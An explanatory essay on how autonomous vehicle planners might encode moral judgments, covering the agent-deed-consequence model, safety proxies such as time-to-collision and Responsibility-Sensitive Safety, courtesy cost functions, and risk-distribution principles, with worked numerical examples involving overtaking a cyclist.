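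The driver's character also interacts with the outcome. The separate effects predict a rating of 5.86 for a good driver with a good outcome, but the actual average was 7.17. An engineer could add a term for that pair, another for the rule and the outcome, and one for all three. The formula would then have eight adjustable numbers for eight versions of the story. It would match every version's average rating exactly, whatever those ratings were, so a perfect fit would be no evidence for the model.

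For a planner with fixed weights, differences between stories may matter more than the interaction between driver and rule, which accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings in the full 2025 data. The effect of character depended on whether participants were reading about the yellow light or the cat, and this dependence accounted for about 13% of the variation. The effect of the rule also depended on the story, and this accounted for about 10%. An engineer who corrected the formula for one story would still not know which weights to use in the next.

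The researchers have also proposed a series of decision trees, which NC State describes as accompanying a mathematical formula. A decision tree reaches a verdict through a sequence of questions. It can handle interactions easily because the answer to one question can change the effect of the next answer. But it needs cut-off points, so somebody would have to decide how roughly a vehicle can brake before it counts as a bad driver.

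### Character without motives

Cecchini and colleagues accept that vehicles are not moral agents in the human sense, but argue that their goals and driving styles are "functional analogs" of intention and character. They suggest expressing good character through acceleration, braking and courtesy at intersections. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* similarly defines automated driving style as patterns of vehicle control that occupants perceive. It adds following distance, overtaking and responses to hazards to the list.

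The way a person drives is evidence of their character. A driver who slows gently well behind a cyclist probably wants to avoid frightening the cyclist, and is likely to be considerate elsewhere too. This inference can be wrong, since a driver might do this only to save fuel, but it is right often enough for people to rely on it.

An engineer can build evidence of good character directly into a vehicle. If a manufacturer tuned the brakes for passenger comfort, the car would look considerate to every cyclist it approached. It could also look considerate while driving dangerously, for example by pulling out smoothly just before a blind bend. A planner that earned points for smoothness would select smooth trajectories whether or not they helped anyone, so the score would measure only the appearance of character.

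One reasonable reply is that people call someone considerate because that person reliably responds to other people's needs, and software can do this too. It may even be more reliable than a human driver, because it doesn't become impatient. On this view, a vehicle has something like character if its behaviour changes when other people's needs change. It should leave more space when a cyclist wobbles or the road is wet, even with no passenger on board.

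This standard is more demanding than a smoothness score, and an engineer can test it by changing the cyclist's situation and checking whether the vehicle responds. It also avoids penalising hard braking when it is needed. Hard braking looks aggressive in a queue of traffic but is right when a child runs into the road, and a formula that always deducted points for it would discourage it in both cases. However, the standard leaves out motives, and most of what participants knew about a driver's character in the vignettes was whether the driver was cruel or kind. Nobody has shown that people would give a vehicle's responsiveness the same weight as a driver's cruelty or kindness.

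Driving style also overlaps with the other two components. The researchers could combine a kind parent with a broken rule, or a cruel parent with a safe arrival, because the story stated each component separately. But a vehicle that passes very close to a cyclist drives inconsiderately and raises the risk of a collision, and it may also break a law on passing distance. A weighted sum would penalise the same close pass up to three times. To avoid this, an engineer would have to limit the style score to what the rules and the risk estimate don't cover, such as whether the vehicle makes a cyclist feel hurried.

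Some features of the human agent have no counterpart in driving style. *Morality on the road* contrasts a car rushing an injured person to hospital with one fleeing the police after a robbery. Cecchini and colleagues use the hospital trip as an example of a positive agent. An automated vehicle would have the same driving style in both cases unless somebody told it the purpose of the trip.

The purpose of a trip should probably count in some cases, but it fits better under consequences. If a ten-minute delay could kill an injured passenger, the delay is an expected harm that the planner can weigh against the risk to others, without any rating of the passenger's character. An abusive parent's injured child needs a hospital just as urgently as anyone else's, and a vehicle that drove faster for virtuous passengers would reward them by putting other road users at risk.

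Counting a trip's purpose also gives passengers a reason to lie about it. NC State's *How to Make 'Smart City' Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025) describes a similar problem with traffic lights. Dubljević says a system should give priority to an ambulance, but not to a vehicle whose owner has put flashing lights on the roof. An "emergency" button in a robotaxi would likewise need some way to check that the emergency is real.

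### Expected outcomes instead of actual ones

A planner must choose a trajectory before the outcome occurs, so it can use risk in place of the outcome. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* defines risk for each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm. A planner can calculate this for every trajectory, and two identical decisions get the same score even if one ends badly.

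The weights from the vignettes cannot be applied directly when outcomes are uncertain. In the 2025 study, a good outcome instead of a bad one added 1.08 points, but the accident in the bad versions was certain. If overtaking carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an accident, the expected loss would be about 0.001 points, compared with 2.73 for breaking the rule. Even a one-in-ten chance would subtract only 0.11 points, so the planner would score a careful pass and a reckless one almost the same.

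An engineer could rescale *C* so that it reaches 0 at a maximum tolerable risk instead of when an accident is certain. That would restore *C*'s influence, but somebody would have to choose the maximum, and the measured weight would not apply to the new scale. The accidents in the vignettes were also minor. A head-on collision while overtaking could kill several people, and neither ADC study measured how much that possibility should count in everyday driving.

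New ratings of probabilities and severities could fill this gap. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* uses this approach to study the moral intuitions of the German population. Even when they imagined being passengers, people accepted a higher probability of a collision for themselves if it reduced the probability of a more severe collision for others. To match these intuitions, a driving algorithm would have to consider the probability of a collision, the number of potential victims and possibly what type of road users they were.

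This matters in the cyclist example because the two trajectories put different people at risk. Following closely mainly endangers the cyclist, while overtaking on a road with limited visibility endangers the passenger and anyone coming the other way. A single score for *C* could be the same for both and hide this difference. Cecchini and Dubljević's phrase "risk distribution" suggests that the difference should count, so an engineer would need a rule for combining the separate risks into a value for *C*.

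People would probably still blame the vehicle more if a well-judged pass ended in a collision, even though its *C* score stayed the same.

### From what people weigh to what a vehicle should do

The ADC model's main attraction is that it puts the concerns of three moral traditions into a form a computer can process. Each tradition has difficulties on its own. Deontology offers clear and predictable rules, but *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* points out that somebody has to produce the list of rules, which is a challenge even for philosophers who ignore practical applications. Consequentialism needs no such list and can settle conflicts between duties that a rule-follower could not resolve. A model that considers both, along with character, can use one to make up for what the other lacks.

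Turning driver, deed and outcome into numbers may also let people cooperate without agreeing on a theory. Dubljević argues that people often agree about practical cases but not about their ultimate justification, and cites the German ethics code for automated driving, whose drafters reached consensus on most practical questions despite considerable disagreement. *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming* would have a person adjust the weights, so the same structure could serve different ethical frameworks. The weights would at least be visible. Dubljević warns that machine learning, by contrast, makes ethical rules opaque.

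A weighted sum combines the traditions in a way that some of their supporters would reject. A deontologist may hold that certain duties bind whatever the benefits, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any duty given an ordinary weight. A virtue ethicist asks what a considerate driver would do in the whole situation, and may not think of consideration as something to score. The formula includes a term for each tradition, but trading those terms against one another is closest to consequentialism.

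A version of the model written in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, might represent duties better. Daniel Shussett and Dubljević published one for smart cities in 2025. Shussett says in the NC State release that it can capture "not only what is true, but what should be done".

A harder objection is that the model only describes how people judge and does not show how they ought to. Dubljević replies with the principle that "ought implies can", often attributed to Kant. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so facts about human beings are relevant to ethics. He adds that the model includes the intuitions behind all three major theories, and concludes that it should be presumed sound until critics show otherwise.

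The principle is too weak to support this argument. It can rule out weights that no vehicle could follow, but a vehicle could follow any of the four sets in the cyclist example, and those sets do not all lead to the same decision about overtaking. The presumption is also doubtful for a reason that Dubljević himself discusses. He warns against treating a social convention, such as paying women less than men, as justified just because it exists. Ratings of drivers could reflect such conventions. According to evidence that Himmelreich cites, human drivers tend to discriminate when they yield, and people who share those habits might see nothing wrong in a vehicle that copied them.

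Cecchini and colleagues point to a "hybrid" method that combines the intuitions of laypeople with the judgment of ethicists, policymakers, engineers and drivers. The experts can then reject a negative weight for obeying the rules, or a weight that reflects prejudice. The final weights therefore depend partly on the experts' reasons, which have to come from outside the survey.

Nobody has yet reported a planner built on the ADC model. In 2020, Dubljević called for tests in simulation before vehicles using the model shared the road with people. A 2023 NC State release, *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’*, described a plan to collect ratings from thousands of people, use them to create algorithms and test the results. In October 2025, Shussett still described simulation as the next step. In September 2026, Cecchini and colleagues listed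 turning the model into a guide for vehicle decisions as a key direction for further research.

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) count the ADC model among the frameworks that have remained largely conceptual. They estimated weights for a rival model from the choices of 89 Dutch university students, using six attributes such as physical harm, legality and moral responsibility. A vehicle could in principle use the resulting formula, but the students were choosing between outcomes of unavoidable dilemmas, so their weights do not determine how long a vehicle should wait behind a bicycle.

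## Choosing measurable proxies for moral concepts

The style and consequence scores in the cyclist example were invented. A real planner would have to calculate them from positions, speeds and times, and somebody would have to decide which calculation counts as "considerate". Poszler's dissertation lists value-laden terms that still need a technical specification. For some common words, such as "careful", engineers already have several measures, and the choice between them changes how the vehicle drives.

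### Careful

A careful driver stays far enough back to be able to stop. The most widely used measure of this is time-to-collision, which dates from 1972. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

time-to-collision = gap ÷ (speed of rear car − speed of front car)

A car at 20 m/s (45 mph) that is 30 metres behind a car at 15 m/s has a time-to-collision of six seconds. The calculation assumes that both cars hold their speed, as *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) points out. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the value as infinite if the cars' predicted paths never meet. Two cars travelling at 20 m/s therefore have the same time-to-collision whether they are 2 metres or a kilometre apart, although at 2 metres the rear driver could not react in time if the front car braked.

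Time headway covers this case. It is the gap divided by the rear car's speed, so the two cars 2 metres apart have a headway of a tenth of a second. However, *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) notes that time headway does not account for what the front car is doing. If the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s, a 20-metre gap gives a headway of one second whether the front car is pulling away or has stopped.

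Both measures give a number of seconds, but neither includes a threshold for how many seconds are enough. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the need for a threshold as a weakness of time-based measures in general.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) derives a threshold from explicit assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers couldn't drive at all if they had to prepare for everything others might do, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst case, which RSS expresses as numbers.

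Its first rule is not to hit anyone from behind. In the worst case it allows for, the front car brakes as hard as it is ever expected to, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. The smallest safe gap is:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*f² / 2*b*f

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the rear car's response time and *a* is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car's guaranteed braking is *b*ᵣ and the front car's hardest braking is *b*f. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

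Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s² and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more, the safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If it is sure to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 36.75 and the gap to 22 metres. The table also includes a slower response time, closer to a human driver's.

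| Rear car's guaranteed braking | Response in 0.5 s | Response in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 73.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 51.3 m |

All four distances are "safe" as the model defines it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the rule is optimal and prevents collisions along the lane, so there is little left to dispute except the assumptions. A vehicle that follows at 22 metres relies on its brakes and tyres to deliver 6 m/s². If they delivered only 4 in the worst case, it would hit the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s, or 27 mph. A vehicle that stays 40 metres back avoids that risk, but it takes up nearly twice as much road and leaves room for other drivers to cut in. An engineer who chooses between 4 and 6 m/s² is deciding whether it is reasonable to rely on the stronger braking, which is the same question a court asks about a careless driver.

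Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulators should set the parameters, since these determine what drivers may assume about one another. The values could differ for robots and humans, and for wet or icy roads. They also show that if a car were programmed to assume that the one in front could stop instantly, it would have to treat all traffic as stationary. In the example, the gap would grow from 40 to 65 metres. Widening gaps in this way at every speed and in every lane would prevent the normal flow of traffic.

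For the same reason, they reject another reading of "careful", which lets a vehicle change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. In most societies, such a vehicle would end up blocking the road. Waymo has also been moving away from excessive caution. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the company has been making its cars "confidently assertive", and that they now cross a double line to pass a stopped delivery truck. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

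RSS also leaves out how the other person feels. Behind a cyclist at 10 mph, the settings that gave 40 metres on the faster road require a gap of only about 5 metres. A car 6 metres back would satisfy RSS, but the simulated cyclist's comfort declined when a car was within 8 metres.

### Considerate

One way to measure consideration is by how hard a manoeuvre forces someone else to brake. Engineers call this the deceleration rate to avoid the crash. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) defines it, for a driver behind a vehicle that holds its speed, as the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. If a car pulls out 20 metres ahead of someone travelling 5 m/s faster, that driver has to brake at about 0.6 m/s², which is barely noticeable. At 5 metres, the driver has to brake at 2.5 m/s² and will probably honk.

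Braking is only one kind of inconvenience. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed a more general measure. They gave the other driver a cost function as well, with terms for safety, speed, comfort and distance from the goal, and defined discourtesy as the increase in that cost for which the automated car is responsible:

courtesy cost = max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in the alternative)

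The planner multiplies this by a weight, λ, and adds the result to its own cost. In simulation, the car left a larger gap when merging as λ increased, and it waited for oncoming traffic before turning left instead of forcing the other driver to brake. The "max" means that the car gets no credit for making someone better off than in the alternative.

The difficult part is choosing the alternative. The researchers tried three: the automated car isn't there, it does everything it can to help, or it carries on as before. They compared these in a scene where a human driver wants to turn right and the automated car is approaching from the left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver has a cost of 2 for turning immediately and 5 for waiting, and the automated car has a cost of 1 for yielding. If the alternative is an empty road, going first has a courtesy cost of 5 − 2 = 3. With λ = 1,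 this is more than the car's cost of yielding, so the car yields. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so going first has a courtesy cost of zero and the car goes first. In simulation, the car likewise yielded under the first two alternatives and went first under the third.

People disagree about this outside engineering too. Some think a driver owes others only what they could already expect, and others think a driver should make room. Oddly, under the third alternative, a car that is already too close to the cyclist could stay there indefinitely at no courtesy cost, because staying there is what it was doing before.

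Social value orientation expresses consideration as an angle. Psychologists use it to describe how much a person values other people's welfare relative to their own, and *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) applies it to a vehicle meeting a pedestrian:

*U* = cos *φ* · *U*self + sin *φ* · *U*other

*U* is utility, so higher is better. At 0° only the vehicle's own outcome counts, at 45° both parties' outcomes count equally, and at 90° only the other party's counts. At 30°, the vehicle will give up one point of its own only if the pedestrian gains more than 1.73 points. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that the best angle for traffic lies between the two extremes. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) combines the angle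 with a courtesy cost and caps it at 45°, so the vehicle never gives another driver's inconvenience more weight than its own.

The angle has a clear meaning only when there is one other person. A car that stays well back to be considerate to a cyclist delays the drivers behind it, and a single angle can't determine whom the car should consider first. Sun and colleagues studied courtesy to one driver at a time and acknowledge that it may be impossible to be courteous to everyone.

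Neither measure accounts for what each road user is entitled to do. A driver who stops at a give-way sign loses a few seconds, but nobody would call it inconsiderate for the car with priority to keep going. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) instead bases good driving on what road users expect of one another, both what they think others will do and what they think others ought to do. That is closer to the everyday meaning of "considerate", but to use it, an engineer would first have to find out what people expect at each kind of junction.

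### Comfortable and unthreatening

Engineers usually measure passenger comfort by acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that goes from steady speed to braking at 3 m/s² in half a second has a jerk of 6 m/s³. If it takes a second and a half to reach the same braking, the jerk is 2 m/s³, which probably won't spill a passenger's coffee. Both measures are easy to calculate for any trajectory, which helps explain why they appear in so many cost functions. Neither accounts for what passengers see, so a car that moves smoothly towards the back of a lorry can have low jerk and still terrify its passengers.

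They also leave out people outside the car, who don't feel its movements. For a cyclist, the obvious measure is passing clearance, the sideways distance between the bicycle and the overtaking vehicle. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) measured it with a camera on a bicycle. The mean was 169 cm, within the range of about 120 to 200 cm typical of earlier studies, but the closest vehicle passed at 88 cm. At that distance, a small swerve by either party would probably have caused a collision. However, clearance doesn't account for speed, so a pass at 150 cm counts the same at 20 mph and at 60 mph, though the faster one is far more frightening.

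Researchers can test such measures by asking people how dangerous a ride feels. For *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 2,164 people short clips of 105 motorway events, such as a car ahead braking hard or another vehicle merging, from the viewpoint of someone using an automated car. Participants rated the most dangerous moment in each clip, giving 141,628 ratings. From these, the researchers estimated how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, using the shape of continuous ratings that people had given in a driving simulator.

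They then tested how well different models could predict those curves from the vehicles' movements. Two existing physics-based formulas had average errors of 1.62 and 2.12 points, even after the researchers tuned them on other events from the same study. A neural network given the same kind of information had an average error of 0.51 points. The movements therefore contain most of the information needed to predict how risky an event feels, but the formulas combine it badly.

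One reason may be that people do not give each cue a fixed weight. The network relied more on signs of conflict, such as closing speed and the braking required, while perceived risk was rising, and more on gaps and speeds while it was falling. At high levels of risk, signs of conflict made up 59% of the network's reliance on all cues when risk was rising, but 40% when it was steady. These results describe the network and only indirectly the people whose ratings it was trained on, but they are still a reason to avoid a comfort term with one fixed weight for each cue.

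Participants may misunderstand a rating question or give the answer they think looks best. Reading emotions from their faces would avoid asking them, but *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) found that this method did not detect when people felt unsafe.

### How proxies fail

A proxy can omit part of the concept it stands for. Time-to-collision, for example, misses the risk people perceive when one car follows another closely at the same speed. He and colleagues compare two clips with similar peaks of perceived risk, 5.4 and 5.1. In one, the car followed another closely throughout, and perceived risk averaged 5.4. In the other, the car ahead braked suddenly, and the average was only 2.8 because the feeling passed. Time-to-collision would identify the sudden braking, but it is infinite or close to it in steady following, so a planner relying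 on it would not detect the risk perceived throughout the first clip.

A proxy can also match people's judgments in normal conditions and then come apart from them. Staying in the lane is usually a good sign, and a widely used score for planners, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), rewards it. Developers use the score to compare planners on recorded scenes, usually over the next four seconds:

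score = product of penalty terms × weighted average of quality terms

An at-fault collision sets a penalty term to zero, which makes the whole score zero. The quality terms include time-to-collision, progress, comfort and lane keeping. A trajectory fails on lane keeping if it is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds.

That rule is sensible unless something is parked in the lane. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that trained human drivers scored only about 0.90 out of 1, partly because they moved over to leave a safe gap beside an obstacle. The researchers then collected 1,166 pairs of trajectories, each including the human driver's, in which the score was likely to misjudge lane keeping or progress. The score matched an expert's preference in 41.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. One expert, the paper's main author, judged all the pairs,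 so the preferences may partly reflect personal taste.

A larger dataset suggests that the problem is real. Sun, Xie and colleagues (*DriveJudge*, 2026) searched for recordings of human driving that the score had rated poorly and asked people whether the driving was reasonable in context. The annotators judged only 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows to be failures. On a test set of 1,083 windows, the score ranked a reasonable drive above an unreasonable one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both studies deliberately looked for scenes where the score and human drivers disagree, so these figures do not describe its performance on ordinary roads, although such scenes are where a planner most needs a good measure.

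According to *The Constant Eye* (2026), developers work around this by ignoring a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This works for recordings, but a vehicle on the road has no human driver's solution to compare with. Sun and colleagues instead trained an AI model to identify which rules are relevant to a scene before the software calculates the score, which raised the 58% to 79%. The rule about the lane is still exact under this method, but a neural network determines when it applies.

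The third kind of failure appears only when a planner optimises the proxy. Progress is a reasonable measure of a useful journey, and most people dislike a car that drives too slowly. In 503 of the pairs that Song and colleagues collected, both trajectories had perfect scores on everything except progress, so the overall score always favoured the faster one. The expert preferred the slower human trajectory in 304 of these pairs, or 60%. In those scenes, the faster trajectory made more progress by being less cautious or courteous in ways the other terms did not measure.

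In their 2018 courtesy simulations, Sun and colleagues placed the automated car behind an obstruction on a two-way road, with a human driver approaching from the other direction and a third car behind. With a low weight on courtesy, the automated car pulled out and made the oncoming driver brake. With a higher weight, it waited. With a high enough weight, it reversed to block the third car until the oncoming driver had passed. This minimised inconvenience to the oncoming driver, the only person whose inconvenience the formula included, but probably inconvenienced the driver of the third car. The researchers describe the behaviour as truly collaborative, though possibly impractical on real roads.

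The behaviour arose because the formula omitted the third driver, and adding a courtesy cost for that driver would probably remove it. The general difficulty is that nobody had foreseen that a courtesy term could favour reversing until the planner produced that result. A proxy that describes human driving well has been tested only on things that human drivers do. In one such test, the researchers fitted cost functions to 100 real lane changes on a Californian motorway, and including the courtesy term gave a closer match to another 53. But a planner searches thousands of trajectories, including many that no considerate person would ever try.

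### Choosing attributes with the public

Engineers chose nearly all the measures above, usually because they were easy to calculate. Augmented Utilitarianism starts by asking people what should count. It is the rival to the ADC model whose weights Gros and colleagues later estimated from students' choices. The framework is utilitarian in form, because it adds up the value of outcomes, but it is "augmented" with attributes of the action and the agent. In its simplest version, the goal function is another weighted sum:

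*U*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ(*x*))

Each *A*ᵢ is an attribute of the situation *x*, such as physical harm or legality, and *u*ᵢ converts it into a value, which is then weighted. Gros and three co-authors argued in 2024 for writing such functions explicitly so that people can update them.

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision‑making in automated vehicles*, tested a procedure for choosing the attributes. They first drew up a list from medical ethics, reasoning that a vehicle distributing risk resembles a doctor distributing scarce treatment. They then wrote pairs of traffic scenarios, each with one critical scenario (high probability of harm) and one non-critical scenario (ordinary driving). For every scenario, 100 participants rated each attribute's relevance from 1 to 5, explained their answers and could add attributes. In the full method, a legislator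 or other authority would appoint the participants, decide which attributes to keep and repeat the process as society's values changed.

Four attributes differed significantly between the two kinds of scenario:

| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the vehicle itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |

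Participants cared more about the law when nobody was likely to get hurt. An engineer who based the weight for legality on crash dilemmas would therefore probably set it too low for deciding whether to cross a solid line on a quiet road.

The procedure showed that people can tell the attributes apart and will suggest new ones, but not that the list was complete. Participants split 51 to 49 on whether the attributes fully described the vehicle's decision. The most common complaint was that the list ignored the vehicle's surroundings, such as whether it was in a city or on an empty country road, and what a crash would do to those surroundings. The researchers responded by adding "environmental harm", which covers damage to property, nature and animals. This accounts for the effects of a crash but not for the type of surroundings, and an empty road matters to an overtaking manoeuvre even if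 there is nothing beside it to damage. They also added energy efficiency.

The starting list may have limited what participants thought of. It included "fair innings", the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain length of life, and a lottery for choosing between people, but nothing about courtesy or pressure on other road users. Participants mostly connected psychological harm with the grief of a victim's family, though the term seems broad enough to cover a cyclist's nervousness. All of them were under 35 and recruited on a university campus, and the researchers say the sample may be biased.

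Participants in the study rated how relevant each attribute was, not how much weight it should have. A highly relevant attribute can still be outweighed by another, and participants did not have to trade attributes against each other or see a vehicle drive according to the result. Gros and colleagues leave turning the attributes into a driving algorithm to future work, so an engineer who accepted the whole list would still need a formula for psychological harm.

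They also suggest that the weights should change when a situation becomes critical. The vehicle would then need to detect that moment, usually by comparing time-to-collision with a threshold that somebody has chosen.

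## Putting harm, fairness and responsibility into a cost function

When a vehicle overtakes a cyclist, its planner needs a rule for comparing a small risk to the cyclist, the passenger and an oncoming driver with a larger risk to just one of them.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner with such a rule. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), Geisslinger contrasts it with the either/or choices that automated vehicles had faced until then. The planner is designed around the question of how much risk each person should bear, which also makes sense when no crash is imminent.

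### Estimating each person's risk

For each candidate trajectory, the planner calculates the risk to each nearby road user as *p* × *H*, where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the estimated harm.

The planner calculates the probability that the vehicle and another road user would overlap, using a neural network's predictions of where that road user will go. For each future moment, the network gives a most likely position surrounded by a two-dimensional bell curve, so the probability falls with distance from that position. The researchers modelled only this uncertainty, not others such as sensor errors about where a cyclist is now.

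Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the change is:

Δ*v*A = *m*B / (*m*A + *m*B) · √(*v*A² + *v*B² − 2*v*A*v*B cos *α*)

Each *m* is a mass, each *v* is a speed and *α* is the angle between the two road users' directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they meet, and the fraction is larger for the lighter road user, whose velocity therefore changes more. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 20 mph runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 10 mph, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, they meet at about 4.5 m/s. The cyclist's velocity changes by 4.2 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. If the car instead hits an identical car coming straight towards it at 30 mph, the velocity of each changes by 11.2 m/s.

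A second formula converts the change in speed into harm between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*area))

*H* is the probability of a serious injury, rated at least 3 on a medical scale that runs to 6. It follows an S-shaped curve that levels off near 1. The researchers fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people in vehicles and for unprotected road users such as cyclists. The coefficient *c*area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The model leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

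*p* × *H* changes over the several seconds a trajectory lasts, and the planner uses the highest value as the person's risk for the whole trajectory. Adding up the values from each moment would be wrong because they are not independent, so the same collision could be counted many times. But the maximum ignores duration. Driving close beside a cyclist for four seconds gets the same score as coming equally close for half a second, although the cyclist is more likely to swerve at some point during the longer exposure.

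### A limit on acceptable risk

Before weighing anything, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels. From lowest to highest, these contain trajectories that the vehicle can't physically drive, those that include a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains any trajectories. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle behind cyclists. Only overtaking exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, so the vehicle stays behind them, however much time passing would save.

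The maximum therefore applies only while at least one possible trajectory stays within it. If someone runs into the road and every trajectory exceeds the maximum, the planner still has to pick one. It then ignores comfort and travel time and compares the trajectories by their risk costs alone.

The researchers don't propose a value for the maximum acceptable risk. They note that society already accepts some risk in exchange for mobility when it sets speed limits. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication, though the public may demand much more safety from automated vehicles. In a 2023 follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, Geisslinger, Trauth and colleagues approach the question through risk-benefit analysis, which regulators already use to approve medicines.

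The comparison with medicines has a weakness, because a patient usually receives both the benefit and the side effects. When a vehicle overtakes, its passenger saves time, but an oncoming driver is exposed to risk without any benefit.

The value would also have to be very small, because a risk that may sound tolerable for a single manoeuvre adds up across a fleet. At a one-in-a-thousand risk of serious injury per pass, a fleet that passed cyclists 200,000 times, as in the invented example with Waymo's mileage, would seriously injure about 200 people.

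### Four principles in one sum

For valid trajectories, the planner adds a cost for risk to costs for comfort and mobility. The risk cost combines four principles:

*J*risk = *w*B*J*B + *w*E*J*E + *w*M*J*M − *w*B*J*R

*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021), an earlier paper led by Geisslinger, had already proposed the first three. *J*B is the average risk of all *n* road users, which the researchers call the Bayes principle:

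*J*B = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*

Minimising it is the utilitarian part of the formula, since it doesn't matter who bears the risk. The equality principle makes that matter. The planner takes the difference in risk between every pair of road users and averages the differences:

*J*E = sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all pairs / number of pairs

The maximin principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to those who are worst off. Here it means making the worst possible injury as mild as possible, however unlikely it is:

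*J*M = (largest *H*ᵢ)^*γ*, with *γ* ≥ 1

Because this term ignores probability, it could outweigh the others, so the exponent *γ* shrinks it. Smaller harms shrink much more than larger ones. With *γ* = 10, a harm of 0.5 becomes 0.001, while a harm of 0.9 becomes 0.35. An engineer who chooses *γ* therefore also decides how severe an injury must be to have much effect on the planner's choice.

The last term reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for them:

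*J*R = *r*₁*R*₁ + *r*₂*R*₂ + … + *r*ₙ*R*ₙ, with 0 ≤ *r*ᵢ < 1

One version of the paper misprints *J*R as *J*B at the end of the risk formula, which would cancel the first term and remove average risk from the calculation. The version that Geisslinger and colleagues posted in July 2022 has *J*R.

### Passing close or swinging wide

Suppose that the vehicle is going to overtake the cyclist and has two valid trajectories. It can pass close, which mainly endangers the cyclist, or swing wide into the opposite lane, which spreads the risk. The risks below are invented:

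| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk (*J*B) | Inequality (*J*E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.0033 |
| Swing wide | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 |

For passing close, the three differences are 0.004, 0.001 and 0.005, which average 0.0033. If we leave out maximin, responsibility, comfort and mobility, the cost function gives 0.002*w*B + 0.0033*w*E for passing close and 0.003*w*B for swinging wide. The planner passes close if only average risk counts, but swings wide once *w*E is more than 0.3 times *w*B. These risks are far too high for a real road, but dividing them all by a thousand would leave this ratio unchanged.

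Maximin could change the decision again, because the planner would compare the injuries from a head-on collision with those from hitting a cyclist and ignore how unlikely each was.

Swinging wide seems fairer because the cyclist no longer bears nearly all the risk. But it raises the total from 0.006 to 0.009, and part of the increase falls on an oncoming driver who had been in no danger. That driver could reasonably object that this is unfair. The equality term compares how much risk people bear, but leaves out who created the risk and who benefits from it.

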